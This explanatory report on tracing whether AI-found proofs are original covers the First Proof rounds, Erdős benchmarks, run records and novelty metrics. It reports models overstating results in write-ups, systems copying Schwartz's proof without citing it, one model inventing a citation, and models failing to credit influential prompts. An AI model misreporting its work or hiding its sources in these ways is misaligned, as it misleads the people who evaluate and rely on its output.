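In one of their examples, OLMo 2 wrote a proof that √2 is irrational, with the right structure but faulty algebra, and the method ranked proofs about √3 and ∛3 as the most influential documents. The model was plausibly adapting a template. Other examples are less reassuring. When a different model gave the chemical symbol for gold, the second most influential document was about the plum-pudding model of the atom, which physicists abandoned after an experiment with gold foil.

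Dagli and colleagues also show why finding a similar document differs from finding an influential one. They fine-tuned small models on text that included 100 copies of each of several competition problems. A search by similarity of meaning recovered about 92 per cent of the copied problems, but it did no better on problems the model had memorised (90 per cent) than on the others (94 per cent). A gradient method, which does depend on the model, found 62 per cent, and combining it with their own method found 74 per cent. These results may not apply to a forgotten paper, which may appear in the training data only once.

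### Records of the run

Evaluators can find out what a system used during a run far more easily than what it learned in training. A full record of the run includes the prompts, search queries and results, pages opened, files read, code executed and anything people suggested. Jiang and colleagues argue that evaluators of AI mathematics should examine this whole workflow, including the exact versions of the model and tools, because a final answer doesn't show how the system reached it.

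Such a record can establish run-time retrieval. If an agent opened a 1994 paper at step 40 and used its main lemma at step 45, the retrieval is hard to dispute. The record can also show that an idea came from a person, such as somebody who typed "try writing the conditions as quadratic polynomials" an hour before the breakthrough. It needs to include search results as well as opened pages, because a search engine may display the decisive sentence in its results. It also needs to include any papers somebody put in the agent's folder beforehand, as the Imperial College researchers did with their 2023 paper on phage tails.

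Investigators can test whether a page mattered by blocking it and rerunning the system, as Anthropic did with its web-search benchmark. The test is more informative if they repeat the run several times. If the system finds the proof in eight of ten runs with the page and one of ten without it, the page was probably essential. If it still succeeds in seven of ten without the page, the system hardly needed it.

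No run record can rule out recall from training, and the Google DeepMind team's scan of its agent's logs had the same limit. Occasionally, though, a record does contain evidence of recall. If an agent's first query includes the name of an obscure author who has not appeared in any prompt or page, the model must have learned of that author in training.

The record should also preserve the system's exact words, because rewriting can remove an unusual symbol or copied mistake that links a proof to its source. Feng and colleagues published their agent's solutions after people had rewritten them in a better academic style, and said they would also publish the unedited outputs.

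### Whether models disclose what they relied on

A model is more likely to mention a remembered source in its reasoning trace than anywhere else in the record. A line such as "this is the argument from Alon's paper" is good evidence that the model knew the paper. A trace with no mention of a source is evidence of original work only to the extent that models usually mention the sources they rely on.

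In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models credit information in the prompt. They asked general-knowledge questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to end by naming anything their answer had depended on. They then repeated each question four times without the suggestion. When a model had given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if that answer appeared in at most one of the four repeats, and as making no difference if it appeared in at least three.

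Nine of the eleven leading models credited an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 55 per cent, but they also credited suggestions that had made no difference, in 65 and 23 per cent of cases respectively. The models rarely acknowledged the influence elsewhere in their responses. A model's statement about its sources is therefore weak evidence of whether a source influenced its output.

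Reasoning traces seem to reveal what influenced a model's answer somewhat more often than final answers do, though not reliably. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models left influential cues out of their reasoning, and others in which models acknowledged misleading hints more often in the trace than in the answer. They also trained a small model to state in its reasoning when a suggestion was shaping its answer. Averaging its accuracy on suggestions that had mattered and on those that had not, the team found that it scored 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in its final answers, the same as guessing. When they trained four models on the closing statement, using the repeated questions to work out the correct label, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.90.

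That training works because researchers can remove a suggestion from the prompt and see what changes. They can't remove a 1977 paper from a finished model, so they can't label proofs that depended on one in the same way. Crediting the paper is probably also harder for the model, since the paper, unlike the suggestion, isn't in the prompt. A trace that doesn't mention earlier literature is therefore very weak evidence that the model didn't use any.

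### Who can establish what

| Method | Outsider with a closed model | Developer of an open model | Closed laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training text | Public collections only | All of it, and so can anyone else if the data is public | All of it |
| Calculate influence | No, since it requires the model's internal numbers | Yes, on a sample | Yes, on a sample |
| Inspect the run record | Only what the laboratory releases, or the visible part of the outsider's own runs | Complete | Complete |
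| Remove a page and rerun | Yes, if the model is publicly available | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain without a document | No | Only for small models | Only for small models |

A closed laboratory can do everything an open developer can, but outsiders cannot check its findings. With an open model and public data, a sceptical mathematician can repeat the search with different wording or look for a translation the developer missed. This makes open models better subjects for research on tracing, although the most striking mathematical results have come from closed ones.

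Searching the data takes fairly modest hardware. At seven bytes per token, an index of 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 32 terabytes. Liu and colleagues run OLMoTrace on one machine without graphics processors. They have released the core software and note that any provider with its full training data could use the method.

Besides searching its data for a known earlier proof, a laboratory could run every proof it announces through such an index and publish the longest matches, with the title and date of each source document. OLMoTrace displays 80-token extracts, which show a match without reproducing a paper. The laboratory could also report how many other papers from the earlier proof's journal and decade are in the training data. If nearly all of them are, a search that doesn't find the earlier proof is more likely to have missed it.

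It could also let outsiders submit a passage and receive only the number of times it appears. It would have to limit queries, because someone who kept guessing the next word could use the counts to reconstruct a document.

Run records are easier to release than training data because they concern a single problem and the laboratory can black out anything confidential. As soon as a run ends, the laboratory could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It could then release the record months later, when the proof is ready to announce, and readers could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had edited it.

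## Tests built so that no answer can be looked up

Evaluators use training-data searches, influence scores and run records after a system has produced a result. They can avoid some of this work by choosing beforehand a problem whose answer the system cannot have read. The problem may be unsolved, a mathematician may have solved it without publishing the solution, or the solution may have appeared only after the system's knowledge cutoff. Evaluators have tried all three kinds of problem, mostly in mathematics.

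### First Proof: solved but unpublished questions

Research mathematicians run First Proof, a series of tests that use questions from their own work that they have answered but whose answers they have not published. For the first round, in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions in *First Proof* and encrypted the answers. Anyone could try the questions for about a week before the team released the answers on 13 February.

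Nobody formally graded the attempts, and estimates of the outcome differ. The Harvard Mathematics Department puts the combined total at six or more out of ten. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, says "maybe eight", along with thousands of pages of garbage. It was also unclear how much the systems had done alone. OpenAI passed material back and forth between its model and ChatGPT, and for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, as judged by people. Even when a secret answer prevents a system from looking it up, a mathematician can still spot which of several drafts is on the right track.

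*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round in which the organisers ran every system themselves. They collected ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system, except through a service that keeps no data. They also wrote down in advance what was new in their proof, how it worked and how hard it had been to find. Such a record, which the phage experiment lacked, stops people from adjusting their view of a problem after seeing the machine's answer.

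The organisers tested four systems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were harnesses built by academic teams, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work. ProofCouncil came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and the other two from UCLA and Princeton. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Together they produced 39 submissions on the ten problems, as ProofCouncil lost one to a technical fault. Thirty expert referees graded the submissions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. Seven problems received at least one passing answer, one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports six passes for its system, while a later First Proof statement implies seven.

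Contributors know that they have not published an answer, but they cannot be sure that nobody else has. The organisers therefore had them try their candidate problems on several models first, which removed two problems. A model immediately reduced one to a result in the literature, and an AI search found a reference from which the answer to the other quickly followed. This screening was weaker than the test itself. Models had only 30 minutes, and contributors could not use ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which three of the four systems relied on, because it was not available without data retention.

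### Translating a published proof

The clearest case of borrowing in the second round concerns paper Möbius bands. A strip of paper 1 unit wide and β units long becomes a Möbius band when it is given a half twist and its ends are joined. Richard Schwartz proved in a 2025 paper that a smooth band of this kind must pass through itself unless β is greater than √3. Mathematicians already knew how to make bands with β as close to √3 as one likes.

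For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the smooth paper with a strip divided into triangles whose corners all lie on its two long edges. When the strip becomes a band in space, each triangle may change shape only if the side along the strip's edge gets shorter and the two sides that cross the strip get longer. The task was to prove that √3 is the limit for these bands too.

Schwartz's theorem doesn't apply to triangles that change shape, so a system could not just quote it. It would have to find its own proof, or recognise that the old paper was relevant and adapt its argument. Schwartz predicted that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could do this fairly quickly, while one who didn't might work on it for years. Schwartz wrote that a correct solution unlike the earlier proof would be wildly impressive.

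The three systems that solved the problem all translated Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil's version follows Schwartz's paper line by line in places and reuses its term "T-patterns" and its labels B, T, D and H, but never cites it. The UCLA system used the same labels and cited two older works on Möbius bands, but not Schwartz's paper. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper only as background to a different part of the proof. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's version immediately if a person had submitted it.

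The mathematics does not require those four letters, and such an arbitrary detail indicates a source. It does not show how the systems got Schwartz's proof. The test machines allowed some downloading of papers, so the proof could have come from the web or from training, and finding out would require checking the published logs. The borrowing was also only partial. In the second half of its answer, ProofCouncil built a band from six triangles, which surprised the referees.

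ProofCouncil did more original work on other problems. One was to determine whether the motion of a randomly jostled string, held at both ends and pushed wherever its height is zero, can settle into more than one long-run statistical pattern. The contributors had needed four to five weeks to prove that it cannot. ProofCouncil proved this a different way and obtained a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated its proof essentially flawless. Copying is very unlikely, since the human proof was unpublished and the two proofs differ. ProofCouncil's proof was a good recombination of existing tools, mainly a published lemma by Khoa Lê and a classical line of argument.

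In another case, ProofCouncil apparently proved a new result but missed a connection to known work. The problem was to find the values of p for which a weighted sum of random events, each with probability p and with weights adding up to 1, always has at least probability p of reaching p. ProofCouncil proved that this holds when p = 1/k for a whole number k, and also for p = 2/k with k at least 6, which the referees thought was new. But it did not recognise that its main tool was, after a trivial change of scale, an instance of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. If it had, it could have used a known theorem to cover every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, as the contributors did.

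ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made the opposite mistake on a metric geometry problem contributed by Larry Guth. It attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers a theorem that the paper does not contain and that was practically the statement the model had to prove. Anyone who relied on the citation without opening the paper would have concluded that the answer was already in print.

### Scoring attribution separately

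In the second round, poor citation hardly affected the grades. The organisers told referees to grade a correct and comprehensible solution no lower than "minor revisions", however bad its references were. All three translations of Schwartz's proof therefore passed. Referees flagged missing or faulty references in at least 22 of the 39 submissions, but the number of problems solved does not reflect this.

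The third round, in October 2026, scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) defines attribution as whether a solution credits the existing work it relies on. Thirty reviewers graded five systems' answers to ten new problems, again without knowing which system had written each answer. The limit for the human proofs was 12 pages, up from eight (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). First Proof also introduced negative scores, to give systems a reason to submit nothing instead of a wrong answer. Siege, Anthropic's entry, left some of the problems unanswered.

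ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself for $36. Jiang and colleagues list four passes for a harness called MerLean, three for Siege and none for Humanize, which used an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). At least one system solved each problem.

The attribution scores were lower than the correctness scores. Reviewers found the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. Therefore, at least three of Astra's seven correct answers and at least two of ProofCouncil's nine had inadequate citations. ProofCouncil uses Astra as its main model, so much of its advantage probably comes from extra checking of references.

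A low attribution score does not show that a system took its idea from the work it failed to cite. Reviewers can mark down a missing reference even if the system found the idea independently, which is consistent with AGMAI's rule for releasing proofs. A high score does not rule out uncited borrowing, because reviewers can notice a missing citation only if they know the work. If a proof took a step from a field that none of its two or three reviewers had studied, they might give it full marks.

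Improvement between the rounds is also hard to measure because the problems and the grading both changed, and Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling the results for that reason. With ten problems, a difference of one or two may be chance.

### What happens when the answers come out

First Proof publishes its results, the human and AI solutions, and the referee reports. Outsiders can therefore check the grading, but the problems can't serve as a clean test again. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), researchers used the second-round submissions to test programs that look for errors in proofs. The agents could search the web, so the researchers blocked GitHub and the First Proof site, then audited the list of sites the agents visited. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a run of another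 system, Ansatz, on the second-round problems with web access switched off.

Precautions like these prevent run-time retrieval, but they don't help if a model has trained on the published solutions. Each round is therefore a fair test only for models that existed before the organisers released the answers. First Proof plans its next round for January 2027.

### FrontierMath Erdős: problems without a known answer

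Open problems don't need a secret answer key, because no one has a solution to leak. Adamczewski and Bloom built the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős from 68 conjectures, which Bloom picked from the 652 problems then open on the Erdős Problems site. A solution to any of them had to be good enough for a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

Each model may try each conjecture once, and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. It must write a proof or disproof in Lean that passes Comparator. The agent has no network access, so it cannot find a recent solution on the web, but it can read an offline archive of 476,000 pure-mathematics papers from before the end of 2022. The archive could still contain a forgotten solution, but its contents are fixed, so an investigator could search it for one. The 2022 limit does not apply to the models' training data.

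In the first results, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none. Astra proved problem 126, which is about the prime factors of sums, and disproved problem 74. Problem 74 concerns networks where, for any n points, deleting at most f(n) links makes it possible to colour those points with two colours so that linked points differ. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network might need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grows. Astra proved that three colours are enough if f grows slowly enough.

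Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total to five conjectures at a cost of over $220,000. One of the additional three was problem 1, which dates from 1931 and was, in Erdős's words, perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as the powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22, and Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes. Astra had also disproved this conjecture in the main run, but the $405 cost was over the limit.

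Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts and proved problem 126 in all four. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs and three among the four proofs. A model reciting one old proof would tend to give the same argument each time, so this variety is mild evidence that Astra was not doing that. The two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same, which could be due to recall or to the problem having one natural solution.

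By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI had listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, with or without AI. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts that month. The count is not a score for any model, because it includes solutions found outside the benchmark, without a common budget. A model trained on the published proofs could repeat them, so the evaluators plan to drop conjectures resolved before a model's training cutoff and compare models on the rest. For a model trained on everything published by the end of October, 51 would remain.

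### Open problems that a program can check

Most open problems ask for a proof, but some ask for an object that is hard to find and easy to check. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) use problems of this kind in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, which introduces a benchmark called HorizonMath. It has 113 problems, including some that people have already solved, for calibration. A program checks each answer in one of three ways:

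- If the problem asks for an exact formula for some constant, the program compares the formula's value with a reference value, normally to 20 digits.
- If it asks for a better construction, such as a denser packing, the program compares the answer with the published record.
- If it asks for an object that nobody has found, the program tests whether the answer has the required properties.

Most leading models scored below 10 per cent. Wang and colleagues report six new results, three from GPT-5.4 Pro and three from GPT-5.6 Sol. They acknowledge that a formula that matches to 20 digits remains a conjecture until somebody proves it. The prompt shows at most five significant figures to stop models from fitting a formula to the number.

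FrontierMath: Open Problems is a similar collection from Epoch AI, with 50 problems from working mathematicians and a separate checking program for each. Wang and colleagues object that outsiders must buy access to these programs. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions. It also estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so no system could pass them. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this difficulty by accepting disproofs.

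| Test | Who has an answer beforehand | What checks a new answer | How earlier work could still supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof | The contributor | Expert referees | A published proof of a similar result, or an answer the contributor doesn't know of |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Nobody, as far as Bloom knows | Lean | A forgotten paper |
| HorizonMath | Nobody, for most problems | A public program | A forgotten formula, or a better record than the one on file |
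| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Nobody, as far as the contributor knows | A private program | A forgotten construction |

### Does an open problem rule out contamination?

Wang and colleagues argue that because the solutions to their problems are unknown, "they do not exist in any training corpus". Adamczewski and Bloom write that choosing open problems prevents a model from succeeding by memorising an exact result. Both arguments hold only if the problems are actually unsolved, and several Erdős problems labelled open had already been solved.

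The chance that a problem listed as open has a forgotten solution may be small, but it can be much higher for a problem that a model has solved, because a forgotten solution in the training text makes success more likely. Suppose 100 of 10,000 problems listed as open have a forgotten solution somewhere in a model's training text, and the model solves half of those 100 and 3 per cent of the 9,900 that are genuinely open. It then solves 50 problems with forgotten solutions and 297 without. Forgotten solutions therefore exist for about 14 per cent of the problems it solved, compared with 1 per cent of the whole list.

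These figures are invented for illustration. If only 10 of the 10,000 problems had a forgotten solution, those problems would make up under 2 per cent of the successes. The share also falls as models improve. If a model solved a quarter of the genuinely open problems, it would have 2,475 successes among them, and the original 50 would be only 2 per cent of the total. Contamination is therefore a more serious worry when a weak model solves one problem on a long list than when a strong model solves many.

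The risk is probably much lower than 1 per cent for problem 1 of FrontierMath Erdős, because mathematicians had published a series of improved bounds. Longer and more obscure lists deserve less trust. *OEIS Open*, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe as similar in method to their own benchmark, has 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and few of them are likely to have had as much attention as problem 1.

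HorizonMath's labels are also less well supported than Bloom's selection. AI agents with web search compiled the first list of problems, which experts then narrowed down. One problem is to find an exact formula for an integral, approximately 1.77425, that comes up in a calculation in physics or geometry. The stated reason for calling it unsolved is that the source paper gives no formula, but somebody may have evaluated the same integral for another purpose, in different notation. Records have a similar weakness. A method that beats the best entry in a catalogue may only match one that the catalogue left out, as the history of 4-by-4 matrix multiplication shows.

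Choosing open problems therefore makes it much less likely that a model already had the answer, though how much less depends on how carefully people have looked for existing solutions. People then need to search the literature only for the few problems a model solves, rather than for every problem on the list.

### Withholding recent knowledge

A model may fail every open problem it is given, and evaluators then learn little about how close it came. If they use a recent human discovery instead, they can compare the model's answer with the human one. Bubeck did this on a small scale when he gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of the paper on gradient descent and compared its proof with the one in the second version.

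Epoch AI ran a larger experiment of this kind and published it in October 2026 as *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as one human researchers had recently devised. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

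Greater inventiveness and knowledge of the method could explain the newer models' improvement equally well, and the experiment cannot show which one did. Neither newer model fully solved the task, though, so knowing about a method was not enough to reproduce its whole benefit. A fair comparison with the older models would require a method that none of the four had seen.

That makes such tests short-lived. The model's training cutoff must also fall before the idea first became public in talks, code or drafts, and that date may be much harder to establish than the paper's.

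### Models that stop at 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a far more ambitious test, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. He would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The test is appealing because nobody would dispute the importance of the discovery, and physicists could check the answer in detail. But the system would start with many of the ideas it needed. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. A system that put these together would be recombining existing ideas, though the result would be one of the greatest recombinations in the history of science.

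Einstein's papers also offer a way to tell progress from repetition. In 1911 he calculated how much the Sun's gravity should bend starlight, and his figure was half what the finished theory predicts. A system that gave the 1911 figure might only be repeating the paper, while one that derived the full figure would have gone beyond it, unless its training data accidentally included some later text.

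Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. A library may date a book by its first edition even though the scanned copy is a 1925 revision or has a modern introduction. If researchers use a current language model to correct scanning errors or write practice conversations, that model may introduce later ideas. The examiner can also give away the central idea, for example by asking how matter curves spacetime. One simple check is to ask the system about later events, such as who won the American presidential election of 1912. A correct answer means that later text got in, but a system that passes this check may still have been trained on a later physics book.

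Hassabis's test remains a proposal, but smaller date-limited models exist. The History LLMs project, for example, has trained a four-billion-parameter model from scratch on text up to 1913. A model that small would not be a fair test of whether AI could discover general relativity. Making it much larger is hard because the digitised text that survives from before 1911 is a small fraction of what leading models train on. If a date-limited model failed, it would be unclear whether the cause was a lack of inventiveness or too little training text.

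### Making a model forget

Researchers could try to remove a result from a model that already has it, instead of training a model without it. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025), a position paper with no experimental results, proposes this as a test of discovery. Researchers would make the model unlearn a theorem, its supporting lemmas, paraphrases of it and results from which it easily follows. They would then see whether the model could derive the theorem again from what was left.

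Alon's theorem about parity checks and cliques would be a manageable example. Researchers would have to remove Alon's paper and any lecture notes or later papers that repeat its proof. They would keep the Chevalley–Warning theorem, because it is a standard tool and a model without it would face a harder problem than Alon did. It is less clear what they should do with a survey that remarks that quadratic polynomials are useful for counting cliques, since that could be considered either general knowledge or a substantial part of the proof.

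If the model then produced Alon's proof, it might have derived it, or the unlearning might have been incomplete. A model can stop stating a theorem when asked and still retain enough to reconstruct it. The researchers could test for this beforehand by giving the model the first half of the proof in several wordings and checking whether it completes the proof any better than a model that never saw the paper. But for a large model, there is normally no copy trained without the paper to compare against.

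A failure would be just as hard to interpret, since unlearning can damage neighbouring skills. As a control, the researchers could make another copy of the model forget an unrelated theorem of similar difficulty, then ask both copies to prove both theorems. If each copy failed only on the theorem it had forgotten, general damage would be an unlikely explanation, and the original model probably relied on recall to prove that theorem. If each copy could still prove both, the researchers would again have to ask whether the unlearning had worked.

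## Measuring how unusual a proof is

Researchers have also tried to measure the novelty of a finished proof by calculating how far it departs from earlier ones. This requires a Lean version of the proof, but not access to the system that wrote it.

A program can list every earlier result that a Lean proof uses, because Lean accepts a proof only if its complete version, called the proof term, names them all. In an ordinary paper, the program would have to interpret prose, and the mathematician can use a standard lemma without naming it. Mathlib's developers also keep every past version of the library, which shows which results it contained on a given date.

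Most entries in such a list carry little information about the mathematics. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counted 308,129 theorems, definitions and other entries in the library, and 8.4 million links, each from one entry to another that it uses. Lean had added 74.2 per cent of the links automatically, for example to record what "+" means for a certain kind of number. The second most used entry is the fact that everything equals itself, with 69,580 uses, while the Chinese remainder theorem is not in the top hundred. Two proofs can therefore share hundreds of dependencies without sharing an idea, so a useful measure has to filter out the uninformative ones.

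### PriorProof: scoring unexpected tools

Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, scores a proof by how unlikely its tools would have seemed, given only the library as it stood before. The program works in four steps:

1. It extracts the proof's dependencies and discards the routine ones. If the proof relies on a very recent or purpose-built lemma, the program substitutes the older results behind that lemma. It then groups the results into families, so that a rarely used name does not count as novel by itself.
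2. It takes the version of Mathlib from the start of the quarter in which the theorem appeared and finds the 32 theorems with the most similar statements. It ignores the new proof at this stage.
3. It estimates the probability q that a proof of such a theorem would use each family. For topology, 90 per cent of the estimate comes from the 32 similar theorems, 7 per cent from nearby parts of the library, and 3 per cent from the library as a whole.
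4. It adds up the surprise, S = Σ w[−log q], over the families that the proof actually uses. The weight w is larger for rarer results.

Suppose the proof of a theorem about compact sets uses three families, one of which is measure theory. Measure theory accounts for 2 per cent of all uses in Mathlib but does not occur in the 32 similar theorems or in nearby parts of the library. Ignoring a small correction for rare families, the probability of measure theory is 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006.

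| Family | w | q | −log q | Contribution to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open covers | 1 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Cauchy sequences | 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Measure theory | 1.5 | 0.0006 | 7.42 | 11.13 |

The score is 14.63, and about three-quarters of it comes from measure theory. If the proof used continuous functions instead, with w = 1 and q = 0.20, the score would be 5.11. A reader can see which tool produced a high score and judge whether it matters.

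Real probabilities are much smaller, because Mathlib has so many families. On average, the families that proofs used had a log probability of −10.1, compared with −12.1 for families picked at random. The program therefore typically gave the families a proof used about seven times the probability of random ones.

### How well the scores match expert opinion

Somani scored 248 topology theorems that entered Mathlib in the first half of 2024. Three topologists, who did not see the scores, then judged which proof in each of 76 pairs took the less standard route. The majority chose the higher-scoring proof in 53 pairs (69.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 58.7 to 78.9). They did so in 11 of the 12 pairs that Somani had picked as clear contrasts, and in 42 of the other 64 (65.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50).

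The experts were unanimous on only 49 of the 76 pairs, so the standard is uncertain. Somani excluded a fourth topologist, who had spent a median of about seven seconds on comparisons meant to take at least 90 seconds. Somani decided this after calculating the results, which is a weakness, but the topologist's speed is a good reason to distrust the answers.

The best language-model judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with the majority on 60 pairs (78.9 per cent). The model alone was right on 15 pairs, and PriorProof alone was right on eight. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five, so the sample is too small to establish which is better. The comparison may also overstate the model's accuracy, because its 60 was the best result from four combinations of model and prompt, and because GPT-5 mini had written the plain-language summaries that all the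 judges read. PriorProof gives the same answer every time, whereas the model changed 17 of 100 answers when Somani repeated the test.

PriorProof was most reliable when the two scores were far apart. It agreed with the experts on 16 of the 19 pairs with the largest gaps and 12 of the 19 with the smallest. The two groups in between had 11 and 14 agreements, so the trend is not smooth, and 19 pairs is a small group.

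Combining PriorProof with the model might work better than using either alone, since they erred on different pairs. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) found that combining two methods helped with a related task, predicting which theorems Mathlib's contributors list as main results. Features such as the length of the statement and proof gave an AUC of 0.783, a language model that read the statement gave 0.759, and the two together gave 0.813.

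None of this measures how well PriorProof detects copying. The experts judged whether a route was standard, and nobody tested the program on proofs known to be copied. Somani says that PriorProof is not an originality detector and should not be used to support findings of plagiarism.

PriorProof also doesn't measure how unusual a combination of families is, because it scores each family separately. Two families with q = 0.20 add the same amount to the score whether earlier proofs regularly used them together or never did. The main achievement in the proof about the non-sofic group was to connect two known theorems. PriorProof could miss such a connection entirely if both theorems were common tools in their field.

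### Proof Perplexity: how hard the steps are to rebuild

In October 2026 Das and Banerjee (2026), in *Proof Perplexity*, proposed asking how easily one could reconstruct each step of a proof from Mathlib and the steps before it. They give each step two scores between 1/501 and 1:

- **Reconstruction** is 1 minus the number of moves needed to rebuild the step, divided by the number of references to other entries in the original. A step gets the minimum if nobody can rebuild it within 50 moves from a shortlist of 500 library results.
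- **Typicality** compares the step's size and choice of earlier results with those in each area of Mathlib. It is close to 1 if the step looks ordinary for at least one area.

The smaller score is the step's recoverability, α, and the step's surprise is −log α. To score a whole proof, Das and Banerjee average the surprise over all the steps, giving larger steps more weight, and take the exponential of that average. The result ranges from 1, if every step is easy to recover, to 501, if every step has the minimum α.

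Das and Banerjee applied this measure to a proof, found by Anthropic's Claude, that more than two-thirds of the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. The Riemann hypothesis places all of them there. One step of the proof, an inequality about matrices, contains 150 references, and rebuilding it takes 13 moves. Its reconstruction score is 1 − 13/150 = 0.913, but its typicality is only 0.048, so its α is 0.048 and its surprise is 3.04. The whole proof scored 388.23. Of its 2,399 steps, 2,032 had an α of at most 0.2, which Das and Banerjee call highly surprising.

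They conclude that the proof is not a simple recombination of what Mathlib contains. In support, they note that Anthropic's own report describes the matrix inequality as the new part of the proof. This agreement is weak evidence, because the method flagged 85 per cent of the steps and would probably have flagged the inequality even if it were not new.

The main problem is that the method can flag a step because Mathlib lacks a known result. Another flagged step involved a matrix inequality that John von Neumann published in 1937. Mathlib did not include it, so the reconstruction failed and the step received the maximum surprise. Its typicality was 0.446, which is fairly ordinary, but the method uses only the smaller score. Das and Banerjee acknowledge that such cases inflate the result, and they advise reading it as a measure of what one cannot recover from Mathlib rather than a count of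 new ideas.

The figure of 388 is hard to interpret for other reasons too. Das and Banerjee worked out the reconstruction lengths from the finished Lean proof instead of running an automatic prover, and they say a real prover might have given different ones. The sizes that determine the weights are also in doubt, because one table lists a step with more than three billion references while the text gives 68,703 as the largest size. A step that large could dominate the average, and this one has the minimum α even though its typicality is 0.99.

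They also didn't score any other proof. A useful control would be a textbook theorem from a field that Mathlib barely covers. If its proof also scored close to 400, the score would mostly reflect gaps in the library.

### When two proofs become one

A third approach compares two particular proofs. AViD, the program that Porto tested on withdrawn papers, has a component for this. It collects the set of results each proof uses, P and Q, and removes Lean's basic machinery and anything already mentioned in the theorem's statement. The distance between the proofs is

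d = 1 − |P ∩ Q| / |P ∪ Q|,

which is the share of all the results used that occur in only one of the proofs. AViD classes two proofs as different if d is above 0.5. Porto tried this on two proofs that √2 is irrational, one using divisibility and the other counting factors of 2. They used 18 results between them and shared five, so d = 1 − 5/18 = 0.72, and AViD correctly classed them as different.

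The method failed on two famous proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid multiplied the primes in any finite list and added 1, which gives a number with a prime factor not on the list. Euler showed that 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, taken over all the primes, grows without limit, which a finite sum cannot do. But the Lean versions of both proofs left out these arguments and called the theorem itself, which Mathlib already contains. Only two results remained after filtering, and one of them was shared, so d was exactly 0.5. Porto concludes that the distance compares formalizations, and that nobody has established how it relates to the ideas behind them.

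The obvious remedy is to write each argument out in full. Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, did this for most of 19 Lean proofs of three theorems, and used the proofs to test 18 measures of how different two proofs are. The most successful measures compared everything a proof depends on, including the results used to prove the results it cites. For all three theorems, these measures ranked the proofs in the order Nikolaou expected, though no other mathematician had checked that order.

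Citations still distorted the similarity scores. One of the 19 proofs only cites Mathlib's version of Euclid's argument. It scored 0.66 for similarity to Euclid's proof written out in full, lower than the 0.88 for a different proof by Christian Goldbach.

Nikolaou also found that Mathlib's proof of Euler's result about the infinite sum relies, through a chain of lemmas, on the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. A proof of that theorem built on Euler's result is therefore logically valid but not independent of Euclid's. The same could easily happen in an AI proof, and one can test for it by searching everything the proof depends on for the theorem or an equivalent statement.

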